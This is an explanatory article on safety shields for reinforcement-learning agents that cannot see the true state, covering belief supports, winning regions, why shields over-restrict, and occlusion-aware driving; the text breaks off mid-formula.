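# Why safety shields over-restrict agents that cannot see the true state, and what information gathering can do about it

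## How does a shield decide what is safe when the state is hidden?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Over many attempts the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. This requires exploration, which means trying actions whose effects the agent does not yet know. A bad action does little harm in a video game but can do serious harm on a real vehicle. Adding a penalty to the reward does not prevent the first accident, because the agent learns from the penalty only after the accident happens.

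A shield is a filter between the agent and its environment that lets through only the actions that pass a safety check. When the agent cannot see the true state, a shield may require each action to be safe in every state the agent might be in. Such a shield will often block actions that would have been harmless in the true state, sometimes including ones that would have revealed that state.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of shield. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Both need someone to specify in advance what must never happen and to supply a model of what each action can lead to. The guarantee holds only relative to that model, so if the model leaves out a way to crash, the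 shield won't protect against it.

Their example is a delivery drone that flies among buildings on a grid while the wind may push it off course. Cells with buildings in them are unsafe. The algorithm marks neighboring cells as dangerous if the wind can carry the drone from them into a building whichever way it steers. It then marks the cells from which the wind can force the drone into a marked cell, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. In their grid, the marked cells extend three steps from the buildings. The unmarked cells form the winning region, and the shield allows exactly the actions that keep the drone inside it whatever the wind does.

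### States, beliefs and supports

The drone's shield looks up the drone's cell to find which actions are safe. In the two-door example, a robot lacks the fact it would need for such a lookup. One door has a pit behind it and the other has the room the robot must reach, but the robot does not know which is which. It stands on a landing, where it can look, wait or advance. Looking shows, without error, which door has the pit behind it. Advancing brings the robot to the doors, where it can only go left or right and cannot turn back or look again.

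The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a finite set of states, an initial distribution over them, a set of actions, a set of observations and a reward for each action in each state. It also specifies P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and O(z | s), the probability of observing z in state s. The two-door example has six states, which are landing-L, landing-R, doors-L, doors-R, the pit and the goal. The letter indicates which door has the pit. The robot can always tell whether it is on the landing, at the doors, in the pit or at the goal, but it cannot see the letter.

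In the example, looking and waiting leave the robot in the same state but yield different observations, so the observation depends on the action as well as the state. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) shows that adding the latest observation to each state turns such a model into one whose observations depend only on the state.

Since the agent cannot see the state, the best it can do is to keep track of how likely each state is. This probability distribution, given all actions and observations so far, is the belief. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

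b′(s′) = O(z | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / Pr(z | b, a)

The sum adds up the probabilities of the ways to reach s′, the factor in front weights s′ by how well it fits the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities over all states add up to one. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so an algorithm cannot check them all one by one.

A coarser record is the belief support, the set of states with positive probability under the belief. It contains every state consistent with the history and leaves out how likely each one is. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, write the update of a support B as

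B′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0 }

The new support contains every state that the action can reach from some state in the old support and that can emit the observation. The update uses only whether each probability is zero. In the two-door example, the robot starts with the support {landing-L, landing-R}. Waiting leaves it unchanged. Looking reduces it to {landing-L} or {landing-R}, depending on what the robot sees. Advancing without looking changes it to {doors-L, doors-R}, so both possibilities remain.

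### Why the support is enough

A shield enforces one of two kinds of specification. An avoid specification requires that the agent enter a given set of bad states with probability zero. A reach-avoid specification adds a set of goal states that the agent must reach with probability one. A policy is winning if it uses only observations and meets the specification, and a belief is winning if there is a winning policy from it.

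*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) builds on the fact that winning depends only on the support, so if one belief is winning, every other belief with the same support is too. To see why, fix a policy and let f(s) be its probability of failure when the true state is s. From a belief b, the policy fails with probability Σ b(s) · f(s). This sum is zero exactly when f(s) is zero for every state with b(s) > 0, regardless of how large the weights are. We can therefore describe supports, rather than individual beliefs, as winning. Every non-empty subset of a winning support is also winning, because the same policy works from every state in the subset, so ruling out a state can never make a safe situation unsafe.

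*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) points out that a shield can be built without probabilities, using only a graph of the possible transitions and the observations that each state can emit. This is useful because engineers often know what a machine can do long before they know how often it does it. For an avoid specification, the graph can include transitions that don't exist, as long as it includes every real one. An imaginary transition can make the shield block a harmless action, but it can't make the shield allow a harmful one. For a reach-avoid specification, the graph has to be exactly right, because an imaginary transition might be the only path to the goal.

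### Computing the winning region

For avoid specifications the calculation resembles the one for the drone, with supports in the place of cells.

1. Start with the set of all supports that contain no bad state.
2. Delete every support in which no action is good enough. An action is good enough if every support that can follow it, under every observation that might come, is still in the set.
3. Repeat the second step until a round deletes nothing.

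The procedure stops because there are finitely many supports. If it deletes a support in round k, every policy starting there has a positive chance of entering a bad state within k steps. Each remaining support has at least one action that leads only to remaining supports, so the agent can keep choosing such actions forever. The remaining supports therefore form the winning region. The support shield allows an action if and only if every support it can lead to is in that region.

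Eight supports can occur in the two-door example: {landing-L, landing-R}, {doors-L, doors-R}, and the six supports with a single state. The first step removes {pit}. The first round of deletions then removes {doors-L, doors-R}, because going either left or right may end in the pit. The other supports stay. At {doors-L} the robot can go right, at {doors-R} it can go left, and on the landing it can at least wait. In the next round, advancing from {landing-L, landing-R} leads to a deleted support, but the robot can still look or wait there, so the support stays and the procedure stops. The resulting shield is as follows.

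| Support | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| {landing-L, landing-R} | look, wait | advance |
| {landing-L} or {landing-R} | look, wait, advance | none |
| {doors-L} | right | left |
| {doors-R} | left | right |

The step forward is harmless in itself because there is no pit between the landing and the doors. The shield blocks it because a robot that reaches the doors without having looked has no safe action left. Once the robot has looked, the shield allows it to advance and then take the one door that leads to the goal. The odds before the look don't affect the shield's decision. Even if a colleague had told the robot that the pit is on the left with probability 0.999, the support would still contain both states, so the shield would still block the advance.

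At run time, a state estimator updates the support after every action and observation, and the shield looks up the allowed actions for the current support. Carr and colleagues also tried giving the agent the estimator's output without the shield. They stress that this cannot guarantee safety, because the estimator summarises the past and contains nothing about the consequences of the next action. Every policy that keeps to the allowed actions meets the avoid specification, including the poor policies of early training, and Carr and colleagues counted no violations by shielded agents in their experiments. The guarantee requires the agent to start inside the winning region. If the robot had started at the two doors without knowing where the pit was, the shield would have had no actions to allow.

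### Reaching the goal

A robot that waits on the landing forever never falls into the pit, so it satisfies the avoid specification without doing anything useful. Designers who want the robot to arrive somewhere use a reach-avoid specification, which requires the shield to keep the agent out of dead ends as well as bad states. Suppose the landing also had a cupboard whose door locks behind whoever steps in. An avoid shield would let the robot enter because the cupboard is safe, but a reach-avoid shield would block it because no path leads from there to the goal.

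The shield keeps a path to the goal open but cannot make the agent follow it. In the two-door example, the shield must allow waiting, because after a wait the robot can still look, advance and pick the right door. The robot could therefore wait on the landing forever, so reaching the goal also requires a condition on the agent. Junges and colleagues call a policy fair if, at any support that keeps recurring, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. A fair robot eventually looks and then eventually advances, and at the doors the shield allows only the safe one. They prove that every fair policy that keeps to a reach-avoid shield reaches the goal with probability one.

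The condition is mild for a learning agent. Any policy that gives each allowed action some fixed positive probability is fair, and most reinforcement learning algorithms explore in roughly this way. A robot that picks uniformly among its allowed actions takes two steps on average to look, three more to advance and one to pass through the door, six in all. In larger problems the wait can be very long, and Carr and colleagues note that the theorem puts no upper bound on the number of steps. If the robot stops exploring after training and its learned policy favours waiting, the guarantee no longer applies, and the robot may never arrive, though it is as safe as before.

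The goal also complicates the calculation of the winning region. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate half the time, or never if the lever is broken, and the agent cannot tell a broken lever from bad luck. From the support {working, broken}, each pull may lead to {open}. If every edge in the graph of supports is given a fixed positive probability, the gate appears certain to open eventually, but a broken lever will never open it. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with the same mismatch, in which the agent reaches a particular support with probability one in the graph of supports but not in the POMDP itself. For a reach-avoid shield, then, each state in the support needs its own path to the goal through allowed actions, and a path from the support as a whole is not enough. The algorithm of Junges and colleagues enforces this requirement. Avoid specifications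 do not have this problem because they depend only on which supports can occur.

### The price of working with supports

A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports, and deciding whether a winning policy exists takes time exponential in n in the worst case. One of the test problems of Junges and colleagues, a maze with static traps, has 65 states and roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ supports. That is too many to delete one by one, so their method builds up the region instead. It uses a logic solver to find a simple policy that wins from some supports, adds those supports to the region, and uses the result to look for more.

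A region built this way may be smaller than the full winning region. A shield based on it is still safe, provided the agent can always stay inside the region and reach the goal from there, but it blocks actions that a complete calculation would have allowed. In the maze, the search had found about 4.5 billion winning supports when it first had a policy for the starting position, and about 4 × 10¹⁴ when it could extend the region no further. Agents moving at random had visibly more freedom under the larger region. Some over-restriction therefore results from limited computing time rather than from the hidden state.

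A shield that ignores probabilities can block actions that are almost certainly safe, however much computation it uses. The two-door example is related to the tiger problem, a standard puzzle in which an agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it, and can listen before opening either. In the original version, listening gives only hints, and both hints are possible wherever the tiger is, so the support never shrinks and a support shield never lets the agent open a door. Belly and colleagues use a variant in which each attempt at listening gives the right hint with probability 0.80, the wrong hint with probability 0.15, and an unmistakable signal with probability 0.05. In this variant, the shield eventually lets the agent open a door, after twenty attempts on average. If the first ten attempts all give the hint "left", an agent that began with even odds can put the odds of a tiger on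 the left at more than eighteen million to one, but the shield still blocks both doors because the support still contains both states.

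## Why does the shield block actions that are safe in the true state?

### Too conservative compared with what?

People judge whether a shield is too conservative by at least three standards: an agent that sees the true state, the best policy that uses only observations, and a level of risk that the user would accept. Blocking an action can be excessive by one standard and correct by another.

The support shield blocks the advance when the robot stands on the landing and has not looked yet. The block is excessive by the true-state standard, because a robot that can always see the pit picks the other door, so a true-state shield would allow the advance. The block is correct by the observation-only standard, because a robot that has not looked can only guess which door is safe. Under the accepted-risk standard, the answer depends on the odds and on how much risk the user accepts. At even odds,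 the guess fails half the time. After the colleague's tip, which put the pit on the left with probability 0.999, going right fails once in a thousand times. The block would then be excessive for a user who accepts a 1% risk, but not for one who accepts only one in a million.

The advance is safe in landing-L and also safe in landing-R, so the shield blocks an action that is safe in every state the robot might be in. The trouble comes one step later, when the robot has to go right in one case and left in the other. Write A(B) for the actions that the support shield allows in support B, and T(s) for the actions that a true-state shield allows in state s. Then

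A(B) ⊆ ⋂ A({s}) ⊆ ⋂ T(s), with both intersections over all s in B.

The first inclusion holds because ruling out states never makes a safe action unsafe. The second holds because an agent that always sees the state can do anything an agent with less information can. An action can therefore be excluded from A(B) either because it is unsafe in one of the possible states, or because it is safe in each of them but leads to a point where those states require different actions.

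The choice of standard also affects how to interpret experiments. In Evade, a test problem, an agent with limited vision must reach a door without being caught by a faster robot. Carr and colleagues found that the shield blocks moves with a very low probability of collision. Unshielded agents that made those moves rarely came to harm and earned about as much reward as shielded ones. In Refuel, a rover must cross a grid without running out of fuel, and the shield makes it turn back to recharge before it might stray too far from a station. When episodes were very short, an unshielded rover did better by taking that risk. It often, though not always, reached the goal in under 13 steps, while the shielded rover ran out of time. The shield was correct by the observation-only standard in both problems. Whether it was too strict for the user depends on how bad a collision or an empty tank would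 be.

### One unlikely state is enough to block an action

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, point out that a support does not distinguish a state with probability 0.49 from one with probability 0.0001. The support shield blocks an action that causes an accident in either state, whether the chance of that accident is almost one in two or only one in ten thousand.

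Scarbro and Mangal's clearest example is TaxiNet, a model of an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centerline of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line as one of five values and its heading as one of three, which gives 16 states including a failure state. The network's error rates come from real taxiing data. The true-state shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the aircraft within a safe set of states. When Scarbro and Mangal computed a support shield for the same model, they found no winning support, so the shield blocked almost every run from the first step.

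Scarbro and Mangal explain that a support shield can block every action when every support the agent can reach (the set of states it might be in) contains states with conflicting safety requirements. For example, an aircraft near the left edge has to steer right, and one near the right edge has to steer left. If the network can confuse the two, however rarely, no steering command is safe in both. Scarbro and Mangal consider the support shield too coarse, which is a fair criticism if some risk is acceptable. But if safety must be guaranteed from observations alone, the shield is correct, because no policy can guarantee that this modeled aircraft stays within its limits. Shields that take the probabilities into account kept some runs going, but many others ended in failure.

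The shield can also block an action because of a state that is a serious possibility. Carr and colleagues describe an unshielded agent in the maze with static traps that could have been in any of several cells. Going south was a good move from the cells in one column but risked a trap from those in the next. Averaged over all the cells, the agent's estimate of future reward was highest for south, at about 784, compared with 733 for the next best move. For the riskier column alone, the estimate for south was −456. The agent went south and hit a trap. A support shield would have blocked that move under the same rule that blocks a one-in-ten-thousand risk.

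### Noisy evidence never rules a state out

Gathering more evidence does not help if no observation can rule a state out, as in the original tiger problem. The same thing happens in the two-door example if the robot's look is no longer perfect. It now indicates the correct door with probability 0.85 and the wrong one with probability 0.15, and errors in successive looks are independent. The robot starts with even odds and sees "pit on the left" n times in a row. Bayes' rule gives

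Pr(pit on the left) = 0.85ⁿ / (0.85ⁿ + 0.15ⁿ).

| Agreeing looks | Probability that the pit is on the left | Risk if the robot advances and goes right | Support | Advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | {landing-L, landing-R} | blocked |
| 1 | 0.85 | 15% | {landing-L, landing-R} | blocked |
| 2 | 0.9698 | 3.0% | {landing-L, landing-R} | blocked |
| 3 | 0.9945 | 0.55% | {landing-L, landing-R} | blocked |

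Each look changes the belief but not its support, because both observations have positive probability in both states, so the shield blocks the advance forever. If the user accepts a 1% risk, the block is correct after two looks but excessive after three. By the observation-only standard, the block is correct after any number of looks, because 0.15ⁿ is never zero.

Suppose a thousand robots each look three times. About 614 of them see three correct looks, about 3 see three wrong ones, and the rest see a mixture. In both of the first two groups, all three looks agree, so no filter that works from observations can distinguish the 3 robots from the 614. A shield that tolerates no accidents therefore has to hold back all 617.

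With an avoid specification, the robot can stay on the landing and keep looking, but with a reach-avoid specification, the shield blocks every action from the start. The robot must advance at some point to reach the goal, and because its look is now fairly good instead of perfect, it has some chance of ending in the pit whenever it advances. The starting support is therefore not winning, and neither looking nor waiting leads to a winning one.

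### Transitions that the real system lacks

The robot's look really is faulty, but other possibilities exist only in the model. An engineer building an avoid shield has good reason to include every transition that might exist. However, extra transitions make the supports grow, and a single one that doesn't exist in reality can be enough to stop the robot.

Even if the look is perfect and the pit never moves, the shield can block a safe advance because of a transition that exists only in the model. The engineer isn't sure that the pit stays still, so she adds a transition by which an advance from landing-L may lead to doors-R. When the robot sees that the pit is on the left, its support is {landing-L}. Advancing would now change the support to {doors-L, doors-R}, and neither door is safe in both states. The avoid shield therefore blocks the advance, and the robot stays on the landing although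 it knows which door to take. If the pit is on the right, the robot can advance as before, because the engineer added no transition from landing-R. The added transition does not lead to a bad state, and a true-state shield would allow the same actions with or without it. It restricts the robot only by merging two states that the look had separated.

The effect depends on which action the transition is added to. If the engineer had added it to waiting, so that a wait might lead from landing-L to landing-R, the robot would only have to look again after each wait. Adding it to looking would not restrict the robot, because the observation shows where the pit is after any change. Under a reach-avoid specification, however, the transition from landing-L to doors-R leaves the robot stuck from the start, because {landing-L} is no longer winning, the first look might lead there, and the robot cannot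 reach the goal without looking.

Imaginary observations enlarge the support in the same way as imaginary transitions, and they are harder to exclude. Scarbro and Mangal estimate a sensor's error rates from labeled data and put a confidence interval around each rate. If an error never occurs in n trials, their interval runs from zero to 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true rate. For α = 0.05, 100 error-free trials are compatible with an error rate of up to 3.6%, and 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.37%. More data shrinks the interval but never shows that the error is impossible. An engineer who wants to be safe and relies on data alone must therefore include every confusion, and then observations never shrink the support. Excluding a confusion requires some other reason to think it impossible, such as knowledge of how the sensor works.

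### Shields without memory

A support shield uses the whole history of actions and observations. A simpler design uses only the current observation and treats every state that could have produced it as possible. That set always contains the support, so if the shield allows only zero-risk actions, ignoring the history can only make it stricter.

In the two-door example, a shield without memory never lets the robot advance, even after a perfect look has given the robot all the information it needs. The shield doesn't keep that information when the robot reaches the doors, where the robot observes only that it is at the doors. Both doors-L and doors-R fit that observation, so the shield would block both left and right. To keep the robot from getting stuck there, the shield has to block the advance too.

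Junges and colleagues show the same problem in a small maze with no sensing action. Three cells look identical to the agent. The goal lies south of the middle cell, and a bad state lies south of each outer cell. A shield without memory has to block south in all three, so the agent never reaches the goal. An agent with memory can reach it even if it starts in one of the outer cells and doesn't know which. It goes north, where the surroundings look different, works its way to the middle passage and then goes south. When it reaches the middle cell, it can tell from its history that this is not one of the outer ones.

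Scarbro and Mangal tested a memoryless shield that also uses probabilities. At each step it starts from a uniform distribution over the states, updates it with the current observation, and allows the actions that are likely enough to be safe. In their version of the maze with traps, where 50 states produce only 3 observations, this shield had almost no useful setting between allowing risky moves and blocking nearly everything. Its safest setting performed almost the same as the support shield. In a cart-and-pole balancing problem, where each observation almost identifies the state, all the shields they could run performed about equally well.

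Their version of Refuel gave the opposite result. They removed the direct signals of a crash and of an empty tank, so the agent had to infer both from its history. The shield without memory was the only one that never got stuck at its best setting, and about 97% of its runs were safe. The shields that used history could avoid failures altogether, but they got stuck much more often. This does not contradict the rule about supports, which applies only to shields that demand zero risk. When a shield uses probabilities, history can raise the probability of a dangerous state as well as lower it. For example, a rover that has driven a long way since its last recharge is more likely to be low on fuel, but a shield that starts afresh at every step can't take that into account. Some of the extra freedom in Refuel may therefore have come from ignoring warnings, although the few failures suggest that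 many of those warnings were false alarms.

### Incomplete calculations

Even with an exact model and a full history, the shield may be stricter than necessary because the calculation found only part of the winning region. Three methods make large problems manageable, each with a different tradeoff.

Junges and colleagues' method builds the region up from simple policies. In the maze with the three identical cells, it can first find a policy that wins from the corners at the top. It can then add the outer cells with the policy "go north, then do what wins from there". The method may miss a support if every policy that wins from it needs more memory than the method allows. Junges and colleagues report that their finished regions matched the full winning regions on their test problems. However, the exact method they used for comparison completed only 3 of the 12 problems within its time and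 memory limits, so the match is much less certain for the other nine.

Stopping the search early misses more winning supports, as in the maze with static traps. But the number of missing supports overstates how much freedom the agent loses, because every subset of a winning support is also winning. A single winning support with 40 states accounts for about 1.1 × 10¹² supports, most of which an agent will never encounter.

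*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) presents a factored method that divides the problem into parts. In the paper's main example, a robot crosses a grid of four rooms to reach a flag, and each move takes it one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. The method first computes the winning region of the room with the flag. It then treats the winning entrances to that room as goals for the neighboring rooms and continues outward until nothing changes. The combined region is safe, but it can be smaller than the region computed for the whole grid at once.

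In one example, the robot starts in a cell just inside the upper right room, with an obstacle to the south. To the east is a free cell, but if the robot slides while moving there, it hits another obstacle beyond. It can escape safely by stepping back west into the upper left room and going east again. With probability 0.2, it slides past the starting cell to the free one, from which it can go on safely. If it doesn't slide, it can step back and try again, and it eventually succeeds with probability one. The calculation for the whole grid finds this loop and counts the starting cell as winning. The factored calculation counts the starting cell as winning only if the cells to the west already count as winning, and they count only if the starting cell already does, so it leaves them all out. The same restriction would apply to a robot that knew exactly where it was, so the hidden state doesn't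 cause it.

It is hard to tell from the experiments how much this matters in practice. In one Refuel problem, the planner earned an average reward of 904.5 with the full shield and 760.8 with the factored one. In a rock-collecting problem, the factored shield did slightly better, with 1,062.3 against 1,020.9. These averages over ten runs measure reward, not the number of allowed actions. The factored shield's benefit in computation time is clearer. In three larger problems, one with 1.2 million states, the factored calculation finished within an hour and the full one did not.

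The compositional shields of Carr and colleagues also divide the problem into parts, but an action must pass the sub-shield of every part that the agent might be in. If the agent never starts in a given part, the designers do not know in advance what it will have learned by the time it enters, so they assume that it might come from any neighboring cell with a way in. The agent's history may have ruled out some of these cells, but the sub-shield can still block actions because of them. In problems small enough for both methods, 75% of training runs succeeded with sub-shields and 90% with a single shield, and after training both reached 95%. Neither kind of shield allowed any violations. Carr and colleagues did not count how many actions each shield blocked, so the lower success rate during training is only indirect evidence that sub-shields block more. But the method did produce a shield for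 a maze with 401 states, on which the calculation of a single shield had timed out.

### Which restrictions can be removed

If a designer has an exact model, a shield that uses the whole history and enough computing power to find the full winning region, the shield blocks an action only when every policy that takes it has some chance of failing. The exact model removes restrictions caused by transitions that can't really happen, the history removes those caused by lumping states together, and the computing power removes those caused by an incomplete winning region. The observation-only standard doesn't require any of these restrictions, so the designer can remove them without adding any risk.

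This ideal shield still blocks actions because of unlikely states and noisy evidence. These restrictions follow from requiring zero risk when the state is hidden, so a better method of computing the shield cannot remove them. The designer can instead accept a small risk, as a threshold shield does by allowing an action that is safe with at least a set probability. The designer can also give the agent observations that can rule a state out, like the occasional unmistakable signal in the variant of the tiger problem.

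## Can the shield rely on what the agent will observe later?

Whether the robot can safely advance depends on what it will know when it reaches the doors. The designer of a shield has to decide how much of that knowledge to count on. At one extreme, the shield evaluates each action as if the agent were about to see the true state, and at the other, as if the agent would never observe anything again. The support shield lies between the two.

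### Three rules for judging an action

The intersection rule allows an action in a support B if a true-state shield allows it in every state of B. The rule takes little computation because it needs no search through supports. *Integrating active sensing into reactive synthesis with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) combines it with sensing actions for that reason. The rule is right for an agent that will see the true state immediately after acting.

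The open-loop rule allows an action only if it begins some fixed sequence of actions that meets the specification from every state in B. The sequence can't depend on observations, so it has to work even if the agent learns nothing more. Such a sequence only has to exist. The agent doesn't have to follow it, and the shield checks again after each observation.

The contingent rule allows an action if some policy starting with that action meets the specification from every state in B. The policy may choose later actions based on what the agent observes. The support shield uses this rule, which relies only on observations that the model predicts.

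Write O(B), A(B) and I(B) for the actions that pass the open-loop, contingent and intersection rules. Then

O(B) ⊆ A(B) ⊆ I(B).

Every action that passes the open-loop rule also passes the contingent rule, because a fixed sequence is a policy that ignores its observations. Every action that passes the contingent rule also passes the intersection rule, because an agent that sees the true state can follow the same policy.

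The open-loop and contingent rules also guarantee that the agent will have a safe action at the next step. If a sequence or policy is safe from every state in B, the rest of it is safe from every state still possible after the first action. The intersection rule gives no such guarantee, because an action that is safe in every state in B may lead to states that have no safe action in common.

### The two doors, dark and lit

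In the original two-door example, the doors are dark, so the robot can tell that it has reached them but not where the pit is. A true-state shield allows the advance in both landing-L and landing-R, so the intersection rule allows it before the robot has looked. At the doors, no action is allowed in both possible states, and the robot cannot choose a door safely. Threshold shields that get their safety judgments from a true-state shield have the same defect.

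The contingent and open-loop rules both block the advance until the robot has looked.

Suppose each door has a window and a lamp lights the space behind it, so the robot sees the pit as soon as it reaches the doors. Advancing from {landing-L, landing-R} leads to {doors-L} or {doors-R}, each of which has a safe door, so the contingent rule allows the advance. The open-loop rule still blocks it, because "advance, right" ends in the pit from landing-R and "advance, left" ends in the pit from landing-L. This block is unnecessary, since the robot sees the pit before it has to choose a door.

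The table gives the actions that pass each rule on the landing, before any look, with an avoid specification.

| Doors | Intersection | Contingent | Open-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | look, wait, advance | look, wait | look, wait |
| Lit | look, wait, advance | look, wait, advance | look, wait |

The intersection rule gives the right answer only when the doors are lit, and the open-loop rule only when they are dark. Each rule gives the same answer whether or not the doors are lit, because neither accounts for what the robot will see there.

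The open-loop rule is even stricter with a reach-avoid specification. Any fixed sequence that takes the robot through a door determines the door in advance, and the pit may be behind it. No fixed sequence works from both states, so the rule blocks even looking and waiting, and the robot is stuck on the landing. Looking has no value under this rule because later actions can't depend on the result. The contingent rule allows the robot to look, because the policy can go right after one observation and left after the other.

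With the avoid specification, the open-loop rule lets the robot look, because the robot can wait forever afterward, which it can't do at the doors. The rule generally restricts an agent only a little if it has a fallback that is safe in every possible state, such as standing still, but a great deal if it has none.

### Driving past something that blocks the view

A car that can brake to a stop often has such a fallback, but not in the middle of a junction. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which Waymo's driverless cars hit road users hidden by a bus, a delivery truck or an SUV. In such a case, the support is the continuous set of positions and speeds that a hidden road user might have. The car may have to move forward to find out whether anyone is there.

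*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) models this as a game between the car and one hidden road user, the pursuer. The state is the positions and velocities of both. The pursuer may start anywhere outside the car's view. It always knows where the car is, and it may move in any way its physical limits and the obstacles permit, including straight at the car. The car knows only its own state until the pursuer comes into view, and from then on it knows both.

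Zhang and Fisac solve the game backward, starting from the moment of detection. For each state of the car, they define a danger zone, the set of pursuer states from which the car could no longer escape even if it saw the pursuer. For each path the car might take, they define a hidden set, the set of states the pursuer could have reached by a given time without coming into view. They prove that the car can stay safe if and only if it has a path, clear of other obstacles, along which the hidden set and the danger zone never overlap. Along such a path, the car can still escape when a pursuer comes into view, and a pursuer that stays hidden never gets close enough to hit it.

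Zhang and Fisac call the phase before detection open-loop because the car follows a fixed path during it. Their criterion is still an instance of the contingent rule, because the car leaves the path as soon as it detects the pursuer. Fixing the path until then has no disadvantage, since the car's only possible observation before detection is that nobody has appeared yet.

The prototype approximates the danger zone with a finite list of escape maneuvers, such as braking hard or accelerating out of the way. For each maneuver, it finds the pursuer states that would lead to a collision. A state belongs to the danger zone only if it leads to a collision under every maneuver. The car therefore needs some maneuver that works for each place the pursuer might be, whereas an open-loop check would require a single maneuver that works for all of them.

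Zhang and Fisac compared their method with a baseline that is close to that open-loop check. The baseline plans a path that avoids every place a hidden road user could reach within the planning horizon, given what the car sees now. They ran both methods in three situations in CARLA, a driving simulator.

1. **A blind summit.** The car approaches the top of a hill at 30 m/s, and a stationary obstacle may lie beyond it. With the modeled braking of 8 m/s², the car needs about 56 m to stop, ignoring reaction time. Keeping the same speed for the whole five-second horizon would take it 150 m, so the baseline has to reject that plan if any of those 150 m are still out of sight. The game-based planner counts on seeing more of the road as the car climbs, and it drove faster.
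2. **A T junction.** Parked trucks hide part of the oncoming lane, and everyone may drive at up to 15 m/s. In one run, the other vehicle came into view when the car was 8 m from the junction. It was outside the danger zone, so the car accelerated through. In another run, it appeared when the car was 15 m away, and the car stopped, let it pass and went on. The baseline stopped before the junction and never entered, because a hidden vehicle could cover 45 m in the three-second horizon.
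3. **Overtaking a truck.** The car dropped back to see past the truck and then moved into the oncoming lane, while it kept open the option of returning. It completed the maneuver in one run and broke it off in another after it saw oncoming traffic. The baseline stayed behind the truck.

Zhang and Fisac don't count stopping in a junction or in the oncoming lane as safe, which explains why the baseline did so badly there. They report individual runs and give no collision rates over many trials. The runs show that the open-loop check can make a car stop when there is a safe way through, but not how often this would happen in ordinary traffic.

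A filter that doesn't count on detection need not be so restrictive. *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) requires only that one prescribed backup maneuver stay clear of everywhere the hidden obstacles could go, given a limit on their speed. The backup maneuver doesn't react to what the robot sees, so this check is close to the open-loop rule. But the check applies to the backup maneuver, so the robot's intended route can pass through places that a hidden obstacle might reach. If the check is about to fail, the filter changes the robot's command as little as it can. In randomized tests against five baselines, the filter had the highest success rate at every obstacle density. It still needs a backup maneuver that works against all the hidden obstacles at once, and the robot at the lit doors doesn't have one.

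### When the promised observation does not arrive

The contingent rule allows the advance toward the lit doors because the model predicts that the robot will see the pit there. Suppose the lamp actually fails on one run in ten. The shield also lets the robot look first, but looking takes an extra step. A learning agent that gets more reward for arriving sooner will learn to skip looking and rely on the lamp. On one run in ten, it then reaches the doors without knowing where the pit is and, with even odds, guesses wrong half the time. The robot therefore falls into the pit on 5% of runs, although the shield was supposed to rule this out.

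The shield can detect that the observation is missing. In the model, no state at the doors produces darkness, so the update leaves an empty support, which the designer can use as an alarm. But by then the robot can no longer turn back. A false observation is worse. If a reflection makes the pit appear behind the left door when it is behind the right one, the support becomes {doors-L}, and the shield allows only the right door, which leads to the pit.

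If the designer adds lamp failure to the model, {doors-L, doors-R} can follow the advance, and the contingent rule blocks the advance until the robot has looked, as it does when the doors are dark. The contingent rule therefore allows more than the open-loop rule only because the model treats certain failures as impossible. Testing alone can't show that these failures, or sensor errors, are impossible.

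Zhang and Fisac limit this dependence in one respect. Their planner forecasts how the view will open up along the path, and a wrong forecast can make the car slow or hesitant, but the safety guarantee still holds because the car repeats the safety check before each step with what it actually sees. If the check fails, the car uses the escape that the previous check established.

The guarantee depends on detecting everyone who comes into view. Zhang and Fisac assume perfect perception, and in their experiments they took the states of visible road users directly from the simulator. They also assume that the car knows the pursuer's state at all times after first seeing it, so the game doesn't cover a cyclist who comes into view and then disappears behind a second truck. The game includes only one hidden pursuer. For any others, the car must avoid everywhere they could go, as the baseline does.

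Nyberg and colleagues still assume that the car perceives everything within its line of sight perfectly. Their planner builds a tree of possible futures. In one branch, visible traffic moves as predicted and no hidden road user appears. In the others, the car has a fallback for the worst case. The fallbacks cover only hidden road users who obey the traffic rules, so a speeding driver behind the truck could break the guarantee even if the sensors work perfectly.

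*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) notes that avoiding every latent risk in the worst case may be infeasible and instead proposes a certificate that keeps the probability of harm within a chosen tolerance.

### When someone tries to mislead the agent

The pursuer in Zhang and Fisac's game can hide, but it can't deceive the car once the car has seen it. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies an opponent who is in full view but whose intentions are hidden. In its main example, a car approaches a person crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A pedestrian can move in either direction at up to 2 m/s, while a Segway rider can move in only one, at up to 8 m/s. The car has to infer which type the person is from their movements.

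The state in their analysis is a pair z = (x, b). Here x contains the positions and motion of both parties, and b is the car's belief about the person's type. Each type θ has a set of possible actions U_θ(x). At each step, the opponent may take any action from

Û(z) = ⋃ { U_θ(x) : b(θ) ≥ ε_θ },

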